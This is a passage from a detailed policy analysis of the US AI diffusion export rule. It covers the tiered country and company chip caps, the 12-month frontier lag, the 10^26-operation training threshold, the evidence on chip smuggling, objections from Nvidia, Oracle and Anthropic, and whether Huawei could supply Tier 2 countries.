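Suppose the company puts as much capacity abroad as the rule allows. It keeps 500,000 chips at home and places 250,000 in Tier 2, so the remaining 250,000 have to go to Tier 1 allies such as Britain or Japan. It has to use at least four Tier 2 countries, because three could hold only 210,000. The 10 percent limit in the leaked draft would have allowed 100,000 in each country, so three would have been enough. A German company of the same size would face the 75 and 7 percent limits but would not need to keep any chips in the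 United States.

BIS added up the processing power of all the chips that a company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. The limits were shares of this total, so unlike the fixed country cap, they would not have tightened as chips improved. But they made expansion in a popular location depend on expansion elsewhere. To place 100,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia, the company in the example would have had to own about 1.43 million in total.

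The 7 percent limit favoured the largest companies. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS expected to exceed the limit. CSIS estimated that 50,000 H100s cost $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. If Oracle had spent half of its planned investment on chips at that price, it would have bought 130,000 and needed almost 1.9 million worldwide to comply. The White House fact sheet said that 7 percent would likely amount to "hundreds of thousands of chips" per country, but a company would need nearly three million worldwide to place even 200,000 in one country.

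Keeping frontier training out of Tier 2 required the separate restriction on training, because the 7 percent limit alone would have allowed a cluster of 70,000 H100s. Running at 40 percent of its top speed, such a cluster passes 10^26 operations in about six weeks. The limit would have kept any one company from depending heavily on a single host country outside Tier 1, which would have reduced a host's leverage over each company. It would not necessarily have reduced a host's leverage over the industry, because a country could still have become a major computing hub. Five companies like the one in the example could together have placed 350,000 H100-equivalents in the same country, and none of these would have counted towards its cap of about 50,000.

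### The disputed placements

Critics objected that the tiers did not reflect alliances or the risk of diversion. Only 13 of NATO's 32 members, including the United States, were in Tier 1. The other 19 were in Tier 2, though Carnegie put the number at almost two dozen. *Trump Should Support European AI Allies* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counted 17 of the European Union's 27 members in Tier 2. One of the 17, Cyprus, was in Tier 3 because it was under an arms embargo, according to Gibson Dunn's list.

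Poland and the Baltic states were the most awkward cases. CNAS described them as deeply aligned with American strategic and economic goals and reported that some would call them furious. It urged President Trump to move them to Tier 1 if he kept the rule. According to CSIS, American officials had marked Eastern European countries as diversion risks even though they were close partners. That may explain their placement outside Tier 1, but the list included no evidence of the risk, which a loyal government would want to see.

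Portugal's exclusion from Tier 1 is harder to explain. It was a founding member of NATO, and its only land neighbour, Spain, was in Tier 1. Members of the European Union apply the same basic regulation to exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, so any difference between the two countries' export controls must lie in additional national rules or in enforcement. Goods also move between Spain and Portugal without routine customs checks, which would have made it difficult to enforce different rules for each country.

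CSIS attributes Switzerland's placement to its neutrality. That explanation fits the criterion of shared security interests, but Ireland is also militarily neutral and was in Tier 1. Israel has close security ties with the United States, yet it was in the same group as Yemen. In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the Trump administration should keep some form of country tiers but treat Israel, Poland and India more favourably, and do more to stop smuggling to China.

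Tier 2 was in some ways an improvement for the United Arab Emirates. Emirati companies had needed licences for advanced chips since 2023, and one of them, G42, got American chips only after months of negotiation, in which it gave up its investments in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and formed a partnership with Microsoft. Under the diffusion rule, Emirati buyers could place small orders without a licence, and CSIS thought the country's companies were well placed to become national validated users. The rule loosened controls on the UAE, which had close ties to China, and tightened them on Poland, but gave both the same country cap.

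Malaysia best supports the government's argument. CSIS reported that Malaysia's data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. It expected ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of that, or about 18 percent. Such leasing was legal, but it could give a Chinese company access to large amounts of computing power without importing any chips.

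The best defence of the list is that it sorted countries by their export controls. CSIS inferred that Washington applied a "secondary filter" for partners whose re-export controls and enforcement resembled its own. Gibson Dunn wrote that the US government believed none of the Tier 2 countries had yet adopted American-style controls on AI chips and computing power. This would explain why a dependable military ally could still be in Tier 2.

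Differences in export controls do not fully explain the tiers, because some Tier 1 governments also lacked American-style powers. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export* found that US allies often have no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule or of the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need licences for American goods. These allies could generally impose some controls on advanced chips, so BIS may have judged them by how they used the powers they had. But a Tier 2 government that gave Washington assurances about its export controls could double its cap without moving to Tier 1, which suggests that export-control practice was not the only test.

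The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) offered a different explanation, that the 18 were allies that had explicitly aligned themselves with Washington on China. This overlaps with the defence based on practice, since chip controls are a large part of American policy towards China. It does not easily explain why Lithuania was in Tier 2, since China had downgraded relations with Lithuania in 2021 over a Taiwanese office in Vilnius.

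The chip industry probably influenced the list as well. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make chips or the machines that produce them, and American export controls on China depend on their cooperation. Limiting these countries' access to chips would have put that cooperation at risk. Export-control practice seems to explain the exclusions better than alliances do, but no single criterion explains the whole list.

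### Evidence on diversion since January 2025

Later evidence supports the worry about diversion more than it supports the tiers. The trade data pointed to $3 billion worth of chips smuggled through Malaysia, which the Biden administration had already put in Tier 2. The five countries that BIS singled out as diversion risks in November 2026 included Malaysia but no European country. BIS also restored the requirements for the groups of countries it had covered in 2023, as Morrison Foerster explains. The choice of the five shows that a government worried about diversion could leave Poland and Portugal alone, but it doesn't prove that either country posed no risk, because a different administration with different priorities made the choice.

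The November rule also puts less weight on location and more on customers and owners. It targets "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS 2026). It counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the licence threshold by splitting a customer's work among several sites. The exemption for American-headquartered companies in the five countries shows that BIS still treats where a company is headquartered as a useful sign of whether to trust it. However, BIS no longer limits the share of computing power that an American company may place abroad.

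PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. His testimony matters because Nvidia profits from selling chips and has little reason to exaggerate the problem. His belief does not establish how many chips reached China or by what route.

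According to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. A headline accompanying The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* alleged that one of Huang's personal connections had enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. That figure is not necessarily a measure of smuggling, because Nvidia could legally sell China some weaker chips.

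The smuggling took place while the controls on China were in force but the diffusion rule was not, so it can't show whether the rule would have worked. A smuggler prepared to lie about a chip's final buyer would probably have lied on the new certificates too. The twice-yearly counts would have made missing chips easier to notice, but only at companies that had applied for validation.

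## How the chip caps were set to trail the frontier by a year

BIS reasoned most explicitly about time when it set limits on how much computing power each buyer could have. The most detailed limits were for national validated users, the companies approved to build large data centres in a particular Tier 2 country. BIS wrote in the preamble that their allowances represented clusters "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" the size it believed developers would need to train the most advanced models. Because the allowances rise on a fixed schedule, they also imply a forecast of frontier growth. If a company's allowance for early 2027 trails the frontier by a year, it matches the size BIS expected frontier clusters to be in early 2026.

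### Converting the limits into chips

BIS set all these limits in TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by length adjusts for the fact that chips work faster on shorter numbers. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so its TPP is the same for both. But TPP doesn't account for memory, which can slow a chip down when it works on a large model. BIS dealt with this in a January 2026 rule that began case-by-case review of some sales to China. The rule required the chips to have a TPP below 21,000 and also limited the speed of their memory (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

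BIS seems to have chosen numbers of H100s first and then converted them into TPP. Every allowance in the schedule for national validated users is an exact multiple of 15,825, roughly the TPP of one H100. The allowances work out to 40,000 chips, then 60,000, and so on up to 320,000.

The table shows the main limits outside Tier 1 and how long a cluster of each size would take to perform 10^26 operations, the number above which BIS controlled a model's weights. The times are estimates for chips that each run at 40 percent of an H100's top speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

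| Limit | TPP (millions) | H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer's orders without a licence, per year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| National validated user, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 | 10 weeks |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 50,000 | 2 months |
| Country cap if doubled by agreement with Washington | 1,580 | 100,000 | 1 month |
| National validated user, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 9 days |

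Under the country cap, training would take 10^26 ÷ (50,000 × 0.4 × 9.89 × 10^14), or about 5.1 million seconds (58 days). Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* converts both versions of the country cap into the same numbers of chips. A developer training with 8-bit numbers could finish in as little as half the time, because the threshold counts operations regardless of how many bits each one uses.

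BIS described the limit on orders without a licence as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". This was right, although the limit reset each calendar year. A buyer who ordered the maximum at the start of 2025, 2026 and 2027 would have had 5,100 H100-equivalents by the third year. If the buyer had used every chip from the day it arrived, training a model with 10^26 operations would have taken about two years and seven months, and the model's design would have dated from 2025.

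### The forecast in the schedule

The binding text gives national validated users the following allowances. BIS said these allowances trailed the frontier by 12 months, so the last column shows each date moved 12 months earlier.

| Period | Allowance per company, per country (million TPP) | H100-equivalents | When BIS thought the frontier was or would be this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 | 2024, first quarter |
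| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 | 2024, second quarter |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 | 2024, third quarter |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 2024, fourth quarter |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 | 2025, first quarter |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 | 2025, second quarter |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 | 2025, third quarter |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 2025, fourth quarter |
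| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 | 2026, first quarter |

Each allowance capped the total a company could have installed at any one time, so a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could add only 20,000 in the next quarter. Chips stopped counting if they broke or if the company sold them or moved them elsewhere. Several validated companies could build in the same country, each with its own allowance.

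The allowance grows eightfold from early 2025 to early 2027, or about 2.8-fold a year (√8 ≈ 2.8). BIS therefore expected the largest training clusters to nearly triple each year, as Transformer noted when the draft leaked. Transformer contrasted this with Epoch AI's estimate that the compute used to train leading models had grown 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Both rates can be right, because a developer can also increase the compute in a training run by running it for longer, keeping the chips busier or using lower-precision numbers. Together, these would have to contribute a factor of about 1.6 a year to make up the difference.

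The first part of the forecast fits what people knew in January 2025. It implies that frontier clusters then had about 120,000 H100-equivalents, close to the roughly 100,000 that Transformer reported, which was the size of the new cluster Elon Musk's xAI had built in Memphis. A validated company in Poland or the United Arab Emirates could have started with a cluster twice the size of those used to train the best models then available.

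For early 2026, the schedule implies clusters of about 320,000 chips. Whether that was a good forecast depends on which version of the text it is judged against. In the December 2024 draft, as quoted by Transformer, the allowances trailed "the size of the largest clusters BIS expects to be built". In the final text, they trail the size that BIS thought developers would need. BIS kept the schedule's first and last figures when it changed the wording, but companies may build clusters of a quite different size from what a training run needs. They also use large clusters for experiments and to serve customers, and they rarely disclose how many chips trained a particular model.

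The best evidence on what developers needed comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. About 32,000 H100-equivalents can perform 10^26 operations in three months, so BIS's figure of 320,000 was at least ten times what a three-month training run for those models required.

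The forecast may still have been a reasonable guess at what companies would build, since a developer with 320,000 chips would rather finish in nine days than in three months. But the lag was meant to come from denying validated companies the clusters that frontier models required. By 2026, some frontier models needed fewer chips than BIS had been willing to allow one company in the first quarter of 2025, at least if the developer knew Anthropic's methods.

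### Why 12 months

BIS did not explain why it chose a 12-month lag rather than, say, six or 24 months. It wanted to give people time to develop safety measures for each generation but did not say how long that work takes.

Twelve months is also the midpoint of the six-to-18-month lead over China that the official gave on the press call. This may be a coincidence, because the lag concerns clusters and the official was talking about models. But it would make some sense as a deliberate choice, because a validated company in Tier 2 would have been about as far behind the United States as officials believed Chinese developers to be. Chinese developers who gained access to its cluster would have had more computing power, but not a cluster on the scale of the American frontier. Nothing in the preamble shows that BIS reasoned this way.

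### Buyers who would have fallen further behind

Validated companies were the only buyers whose fixed allowances kept pace with the frontier. The country cap on ordinary licences stayed the same for all three years, so it would have shrunk relative to the frontier as clusters grew. By BIS's implied forecast, 50,000 H100-equivalents came to about 42 percent of a frontier cluster at the start of 2025 and 16 percent at the start of 2026. At the same growth rate, the figure would have been between 5 and 6 percent at the start of 2027. These percentages overstate how close a country could come to the frontier, because all its ordinary licence holders had to share the cap, while a frontier cluster typically serves one developer.

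Because BIS capped processing power, better chips would not have loosened the cap, as they would have if it had limited the number of chips. Nvidia's GB200 performs 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 40,000, so a country could have filled its cap with slightly under 20,000 of them instead of 50,000 H100s. Replacing old chips with new ones would have saved the country space and electricity but added no computing power.

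By the end of 2027, a country at its cap would have had about as much total computing power as BIS thought a single frontier cluster needed in the spring of 2024, a lag of more than three and a half years. Harithas (2025), in an analysis for CSIS, expected countries with money and AI ambitions to resent being "deliberately kept a generation behind". A country with no validated companies would have been more than one generation behind.

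BIS wrote in the preamble that the country allocations would limit the risk of diversion and encourage companies to qualify as validated users. A cap that tightened in relative terms every year would have strengthened that incentive, since by 2027 one validated company could receive more than six times as much as an entire country could otherwise receive. Validation also came with security and reporting requirements that BIS could not impose on a foreign company that didn't need its approval.

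The cap would also have rewarded countries whose companies moved early. BIS planned to add up the licences it had granted and post the totals online. A company that waited to see how the market developed could have found that others had used up the allocation.

The leaked draft's country cap started at 507 million TPP in 2025, about 32,000 H100-equivalents, and rose to 1,020 million by 2027, about 64,000. The final cap of 790 million was 56 percent higher than the draft's in 2025 and 23 percent lower in 2027. Neither version would have kept up with the frontier, because even the draft's cap only doubled over a period in which BIS expected frontier clusters to grow eightfold.

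Universal validated users had no fixed cap, so the largest American companies could have installed far more than 320,000 H100-equivalents in Tier 2 countries as they grew.

### Why the figures stopped at 2027

BIS called its allowances a "three-year roadmap" that would give the industry some predictability. For later years it promised only annual reviews with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, because conditions were changing.

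Forecast errors compound, which supports this caution. Suppose BIS expected clusters to grow 2.8-fold a year and they actually grew 4.5-fold. Its forecast would be too low by a factor of 1.6 after one year, about four after three years and about ten after five. A one-year lag means little if the forecast behind it is wrong by a factor of ten, so BIS would have had to correct a longer schedule anyway.

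Even the three-year schedule would not have kept the lag at 12 months throughout. The allowance rises every quarter until the start of 2027, then stays flat for the rest of that year. By the last quarter of 2027, a validated company would have been limited to the size that BIS expected at the frontier 21 months earlier, in the first quarter of 2026. BIS did not comment on this, but it may have expected to revise the figures before then.

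It is unclear what would have happened in 2028 if BIS had not revised the caps. The binding text sets the country cap for 2025 through 2027, but the preamble says that the licensing policies would continue "absent regulatory changes". If the old figures had stayed in place, the rule would have become stricter every year without any new decision. That would have been strange, because BIS had declined to predict what security would require after 2027.

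The schedule shows how long a delay BIS wanted. The critical-window argument also requires that a delay of about a year matter more in these particular years than in others, and the schedule gives no reason to think it does.

### The conditions on frontier training

A company one year behind the frontier can still train a model of any fixed size, just later than the leaders. A national validated user could have performed 10^26 operations in ten weeks under its first allowance and in nine days under its last. BIS had written that models trained with this much computation would make serious attacks significantly easier. If so, the caps alone would have ensured that larger clusters existed elsewhere, but would not have kept such models from being trained in Tier 2.

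BIS restricted the training itself through separate conditions, which depended on how a company had obtained its chips:

- Validated users of both kinds needed permission to train a controlled model outside Tier 1 or to rent out chips for such training to companies from outside it. The words "in whole or in part" prevented a company from splitting a training run between, say, Frankfurt and Warsaw.
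- Companies that received chips in Tier 1 without a licence had to certify that they would not rent them out for such training to companies based outside Tier 1.
- Holders of ordinary licences in Tier 2 faced no general ban on training in the binding text, but BIS could attach conditions to each licence.
- Buyers who used the exception for small orders faced no specific ban either. BIS relied on their having too few chips.

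The control on ordinary licences was the weakest of these. Suppose a Brazilian company had obtained most of Brazil's cap under a licence that did not mention training. It could have trained a controlled model in a little over two months. The control on weights would then have applied, because BIS extended it to models trained abroad on chips that depended on American technology. The company would have needed a licence to send the weights to another country or to another company in Brazil, and BIS would have applied a presumption of denial.

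On a plain reading of the text, though, the company could have kept and used the model. It could also have published the weights, which would have removed them from the control. BIS accepted that risk because it judged that open models did more good than harm at the time, and it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

BIS presumably found the Brazilian case acceptable because the model would have been behind the frontier by then. The preamble says that ordinary licences would let countries develop "any AI models short of the frontier". BIS was therefore using two different ideas of a dangerous model. The caps followed a frontier that moved every year, while the threshold for needing permission to train stayed at 10^26 operations unless published models caught up, however far the frontier had moved.

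### Whether 10^26 operations marked the frontier

A threshold measured in operations has a practical advantage over a test of what a model can do. As BIS noted in the preamble, developers set a "compute budget" before training, so they know in advance whether they will need permission. A test of the finished model comes too late to decide where a company may train it.

Gibson Dunn predicted in January 2025 that BIS would probably raise the threshold over time. That made sense if each generation took more compute than the last, since a fixed threshold would eventually catch ordinary models. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the threshold was already too high to catch many of the best models. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that many of Anthropic's models had used far fewer than 10^26 operations, according to a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*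 (2026). The totals include the later stages of training as well as the first, according to a clarification cited by LessWrong user backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

If the diffusion rule had been in force in 2026, its control on model weights would not have covered most of the Claude models released that year. Some of the models it would have missed were much more capable than anything available in January 2025. A validated company in Tier 2 could also have trained models with the same number of operations without asking BIS. BIS may have been right about what the next generation of models could do, but it was wrong to expect the number of operations to identify them.

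There are reasons not to dismiss the threshold completely. Kaplan wrote only about most models, and Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that the statement was consistent with Anthropic's most capable lines, Mythos and Fable, having used more. The government restricted those lines in June 2026. The statement also covers only released models, and 机器之心 reports that Anthropic had three unreleased ones, the latest of which was much more capable than Fable 5.2. So 10^26 operations may still have separated the very best models from the rest. One company's figures are also little evidence of how much compute its competitors used.

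But the underlying problem is general, because training keeps getting more efficient. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* estimates this effect by comparing models' capabilities with the compute used to train them, which outsiders usually have to guess. If their guesses are too high for recent models, as McCandlish said they often were for Anthropic's, efficiency has probably improved faster than they thought.

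The rule's way of counting operations would have made this worse. BIS counted those used in training and fine-tuning but not those used to collect and curate training data. A developer could use a large model to select or write examples for a smaller one, which would benefit from the larger model's abilities while only its own training would clearly count towards the threshold.

Kaplan's article discusses pretraining loss as a possible alternative to counting operations. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based partly on this measure, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss would reflect some of the efficiency gains that a count of operations misses, because a better method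 can reach a lower loss with the same compute. But Kaplan points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A regulator relying on loss would therefore miss much of what makes recent models useful or dangerous.

The diffusion rule already contained a measure that covers both stages. BIS planned to average scores on widely used benchmarks to decide which models were no better than the best published one. Benchmarks measure abilities more directly than compute or loss does, but developers can tune their models to them, and no one has the final scores before training ends. A better rule might have used compute to decide where a company could train a model, and tests of the finished model to decide where the company could send its weights.

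### A year behind in chips and a few months behind in ability

Efficiency gains would also have shortened the caps' lag. BIS measured the lag in hardware, but a company with an older generation's worth of chips can still use this year's training methods. Suppose that frontier clusters grow 2.8-fold a year and that training becomes six times as efficient each year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated. Effective training compute would then grow about 17-fold a year. A company with equally good methods but a cluster 2.8 times smaller than the frontier's would be ln 2.8 / ln 17 ≈ 0.36 years behind, or a little over four months.

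How realistic this is depends on how quickly methods spread. If leading developers kept their methods secret and others took a year to work them out, the lag in ability would return to 12 months. But researchers publish, change jobs and study each other's models, so a validated company in Tier 2 would probably have been four to 12 months behind. That lag might still be worth having for anyone who believes that even a few months could be decisive, but it is a good deal less than the year that BIS's wording suggests.

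The backslashN post called Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that would slow the spread of AI by monitoring large clusters, because dangerous training might soon be possible on clusters too small to monitor. The same objection applies to the diffusion rule, which placed few restrictions on buyers of up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year. Running at 40 percent of top speed, that many chips can perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in a year, a fifth of the threshold.

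The objection is strongest when applied only to the final training run. Developers also need chips for experiments to find better methods, and Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company with 40,000 chips might reproduce an efficient training run once it knew how, but it could test far fewer new ideas than a competitor with ten times as many. The caps might therefore have been better at slowing research in Tier 2 than at preventing any particular model from being trained there, although BIS had based them on the size of training clusters.

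## Whether a short window justified the cost to partner countries

The caps would have restricted dozens of countries that were not rivals of the United States. CSIS argued in February 2025 that whether this was wise depended largely on how soon AGI would come. Alienating Tier 2 countries might be acceptable if officials thought AGI was two or three years away and its spread very dangerous. But if they wanted long-term control of the world's AI systems, the rule might undermine that goal, because countries that resented it would look for other suppliers.

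A simple inequality shows how the verdict turns on timing. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured its terms. Call a capability "decisive" if the country that has it first gains a lasting advantage. Let p be the chance that decisive capabilities arrive while the caps hold, B the benefit of the caps if that happens, and C their cost, after subtracting everyday gains such as less smuggling. The caps are worth having if

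p × B > C, or equivalently p > C / B.

The rule would break even with a 10 percent chance of producing a benefit ten times its cost, or a 50 percent chance of producing one twice its cost. Two people who agree on how the caps would affect Poland or Malaysia can therefore still disagree about the rule, because one expects AGI in 2027 and the other in the 2040s.

B is easy to overstate because it is only the difference the caps would make, not the whole value of reaching AGI first. It is much smaller if American companies would have got there first anyway, or if China could copy the result within months. C could also be negative, if the everyday gains outweigh the harm to partners. Someone who thinks they do should support the caps whatever the value of p. The preamble's case supports roughly this conclusion, since it does not rely on a forecast of AGI.

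### The cost to partner countries

CSIS expected Malaysia to lose the most, followed by India. India had about three gigawatts of data centres planned, and the businessman Mukesh Ambani had announced a further campus of the same size in Gujarat, costing $20 billion to $30 billion. In Brazil, the company Scala had proposed a 4.75-gigawatt "AI City" for more than $90 billion.

These plans were far larger than the caps allowed. A national validated user's full allowance for 2027 was about 127,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. At 1,200 watts each, they would draw roughly 150 megawatts before cooling, a twentieth of the power planned for the Gujarat campus. The cap on ordinary licences for a whole country was equivalent to about 24 megawatts.

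American cloud companies could have filled some of the remaining space as universal validated users, and CSIS thought many owners would have had to rent to them. Developers typically build data centres with borrowed money and count on tenants moving in quickly. A local operator waiting for Washington's approval would still have owed loan payments, while an American tenant could have installed chips immediately. Partner countries might therefore have kept many of their data centres but lost control of the computers inside. CSIS described this dependence on American companies as the rule's theory of success.

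Defenders of the caps often argued that few Tier 2 countries were serious contenders in AI research anyway. CSIS replied that telling a country it may not try is very different from telling it that it was never going to win. Data on existing capacity don't measure the harm of being forbidden to try, which is also hard to quantify.

### What the companies objected to

In a statement on 13 January 2025, Nvidia called the rule a "sweeping overreach" that would give officials control over how American companies design and market computers worldwide. Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, wrote that the rule would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and would weaken the innovation that had kept the United States ahead.

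If Finkle was right about security, B is zero and no forecast of AGI could justify the caps. His objection did not depend on whether a critical window existed, and he took no position on that. But he gave little argument for his claim about security, and he did not mention smuggling or Chinese companies renting chips. Nvidia also had a lot to lose, because it earned more from chips sold abroad than at home, as Fortune (2025) reported.

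The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Meta (Freifeld, Reuters), had objected before the rule came out. Its president, Jason Oxman, warned in a letter to Raimondo that competitors would be eager to meet the demand that American companies could not. He wrote that if the United States lost its advantage, it would be "difficult, if not impossible, to regain in the future" (quoted in Fox Business).

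Oxman was also making a critical-window argument. He agreed that the United States could lose its advantage, perhaps irreversibly, but he expected the rule to cause the loss. CSIS described how that could happen. A customer who changes suppliers has to move data, retrain staff and rebuild applications, so few change back. In January 2025 the difficulty of switching favoured American companies, which already had most of the customers. It would hurt them only where a rival won the customers first, so Oxman's warning depended on a rival having chips to sell.

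Oracle, a cloud company with large plans in Malaysia, accepted more of the government's case. Glueck (2025), an Oracle executive vice president, wrote in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* that the United States must control the use of AI chips abroad for developing weapons of mass destruction and for frontier training that could lead to AGI. He did not say how close AGI was. He objected that BIS would regulate almost all commercial cloud computing to reach a few dangerous projects, when most customers used the chips for tasks such as detecting fraud or improving search results.

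Glueck wanted the government to find the very large data centres, identify who controlled them and who their customers were, and regulate only those data centres. He thought they would be easy to find because they use so much power that "you can see them from Mars". In terms of the inequality, his proposal was meant to keep most of the benefit at much less of the cost.

This proposal is weak because size is a poor guide to danger. Glueck described frontier training as work for hundreds of thousands of chips, but the figures from Transformer and Kaplan show that far fewer were enough for the best models of January 2025 and for some frontier models of 2026. A rule aimed only at giant sites would have missed the training of those models. Glueck's distinction between frontier training and ordinary use is more persuasive than his method of identifying frontier training. BIS drew a similar distinction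 when it required permission for frontier training outside Tier 1, and it could have kept that requirement without the caps.

Glueck also claimed that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80 percent. This is hard to believe, since most of the world's AI data-centre capacity was in Tier 1, where the caps did not apply.

### Drift towards other suppliers and open models

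CSIS worried less about lost sales than about what Tier 2 governments would do over the following decade. It thought some might pursue a "Third Way", pooling money to develop chips good enough for everyday AI, though well short of Nvidia's best. It did not expect them to side openly with China. They could design chips for narrow industrial tasks, or build on RISC-V, a free and open standard for processor design. CSIS acknowledged that most work on RISC-V chips for AI was at an early stage.

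Open models offered a quicker alternative. The rule exempted published weights, which gave countries short of chips a reason to favour them. But CSIS thought a Tier 2 developer might be unable to train an open model at the frontier. It would probably have to rent the chips, and a cautious cloud company might refuse because the developer could not prove in advance that it would publish the weights. CSIS therefore expected these countries to turn to smaller, more efficient open models, many of which would come from China.

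This objection doesn't settle whether the window was real. Designing a chip and finding a factory to make it takes years, so a Third Way could hardly have weakened American control before the end of 2027. If AGI arrived by then, partners' drift away from the United States would have come too late to matter much. If it didn't, the United States would have given its partners a lasting reason to depend on it less. A government could adopt open models much faster, since it can download one in an afternoon, but the rule would have allowed that anyway.

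### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic agreed that there was a window and thought it was a reason to act at once. In its April 2025 comment, it tied the "strategic window" to the arrival of powerful AI, but it also wrote that export controls had the most leverage while American chips were much better than Chinese ones. By this second argument, the window closes when foreign buyers can get a good substitute, whether or not anyone has built powerful AI by then.

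Anthropic also answered the fear of lost sales by arguing that chips and electrical equipment were so scarce that companies could not build enough AI infrastructure both in the United States and abroad in the near term. If so, Nvidia would soon have sold the chips it could not sell in Malaysia to buyers in Texas or Japan, and the caps would have changed where chips went more than how many Nvidia sold. This argument holds only during a shortage, and Malaysia would still have gone without those chips.

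Anthropic warned, less convincingly, that without controls the United States could become a net consumer of compute within three to five years, dependent on foreign data centres even for its own needs. Foreign subsidies and cheap power attract companies, but the United States started well ahead, and CSIS cited a projection that campuses adding more than ten gigawatts of capacity would open there within two years.

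Even Anthropic suggested changing BIS's tiers so that countries with strong data-centre security and technology controls could move up and receive more chips. Where the risk of smuggling was high, it wanted countries to reach a formal agreement with the US government before American companies could supply data centres there with more than 50,000 chips. CSIS proposed an intermediate "Tier 2A" with larger allowances for countries that had invested heavily and would enforce export controls better. The similarity between the two proposals suggests that BIS could have considerably reduced the burden on partner countries without giving up its main aim. Anthropic was stricter than BIS on one point, as it wanted to lower the limit of 1,700 H100s that a buyer could order without a licence.

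### Whether China could supply the world

Both Anthropic and the government's critics needed to know how soon Chinese chipmakers could replace American ones. CSIS thought they could not in the short term. Of the 263 AI models whose hardware Epoch AI had identified, only two had used Huawei's Ascend chips. CSIS also cited a projection that China would have made 1.8 million Ascend chips by the end of 2025, while American companies would have installed 14.3 million faster chips in the United States alone.

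On those figures, China could have exported some chips. Huawei would have needed about 63,000 Ascend 910C chips, or 3.5 percent of the projected 1.8 million, to match one country's cap of 50,000 H100-equivalents. Beijing could therefore have supplied one favoured country. Supplying 20 countries on the same scale would have taken about 70 percent of that total, at a time when Chinese companies wanted the chips themselves.

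The evidence from 2026 mostly supports CSIS. In September, Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand and had recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still trained their models largely on Nvidia chips and used Chinese chips mainly to run the finished models. Few outside programmers used Huawei's AI chip software, which had 5,270 developers a month according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

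Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, reported in August that Huawei had spent more than a year looking for foreign buyers for its chips without completing a sale. It had now offered the Egyptian government 2,008 chips, which together had roughly the capability of a few hundred of Nvidia's best. By comparison, DeepSeek was planning to put about 80 times as many Huawei chips into a single data centre in Inner Mongolia.

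The Egyptian case also shows that the caps would not necessarily have pushed a country towards Huawei. If "a few hundred" means 500 or fewer, and the Nvidia chips are comparable to the GB200, the whole offer amounted to at most about 1,260 H100-equivalents. Under the diffusion rule, one Egyptian buyer could have ordered more than that from Nvidia in a year without a licence. The State Department responded to Huawei's bid by trying to assemble a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) reports that China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Cairo in September and agreed to expand cooperation on AI, but that the big technology deal went to the United States.

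Malaysia is a more serious warning because in September it was leaning towards Huawei for a $494 million project meant to give it more control over national data, despite strong opposition from the Trump administration, as Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reported. Choosing Huawei would be the first known case of a foreign government picking Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. But Wang (*Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, 2026) noted that the government had not announced a decision and that the number of chips was unclear.

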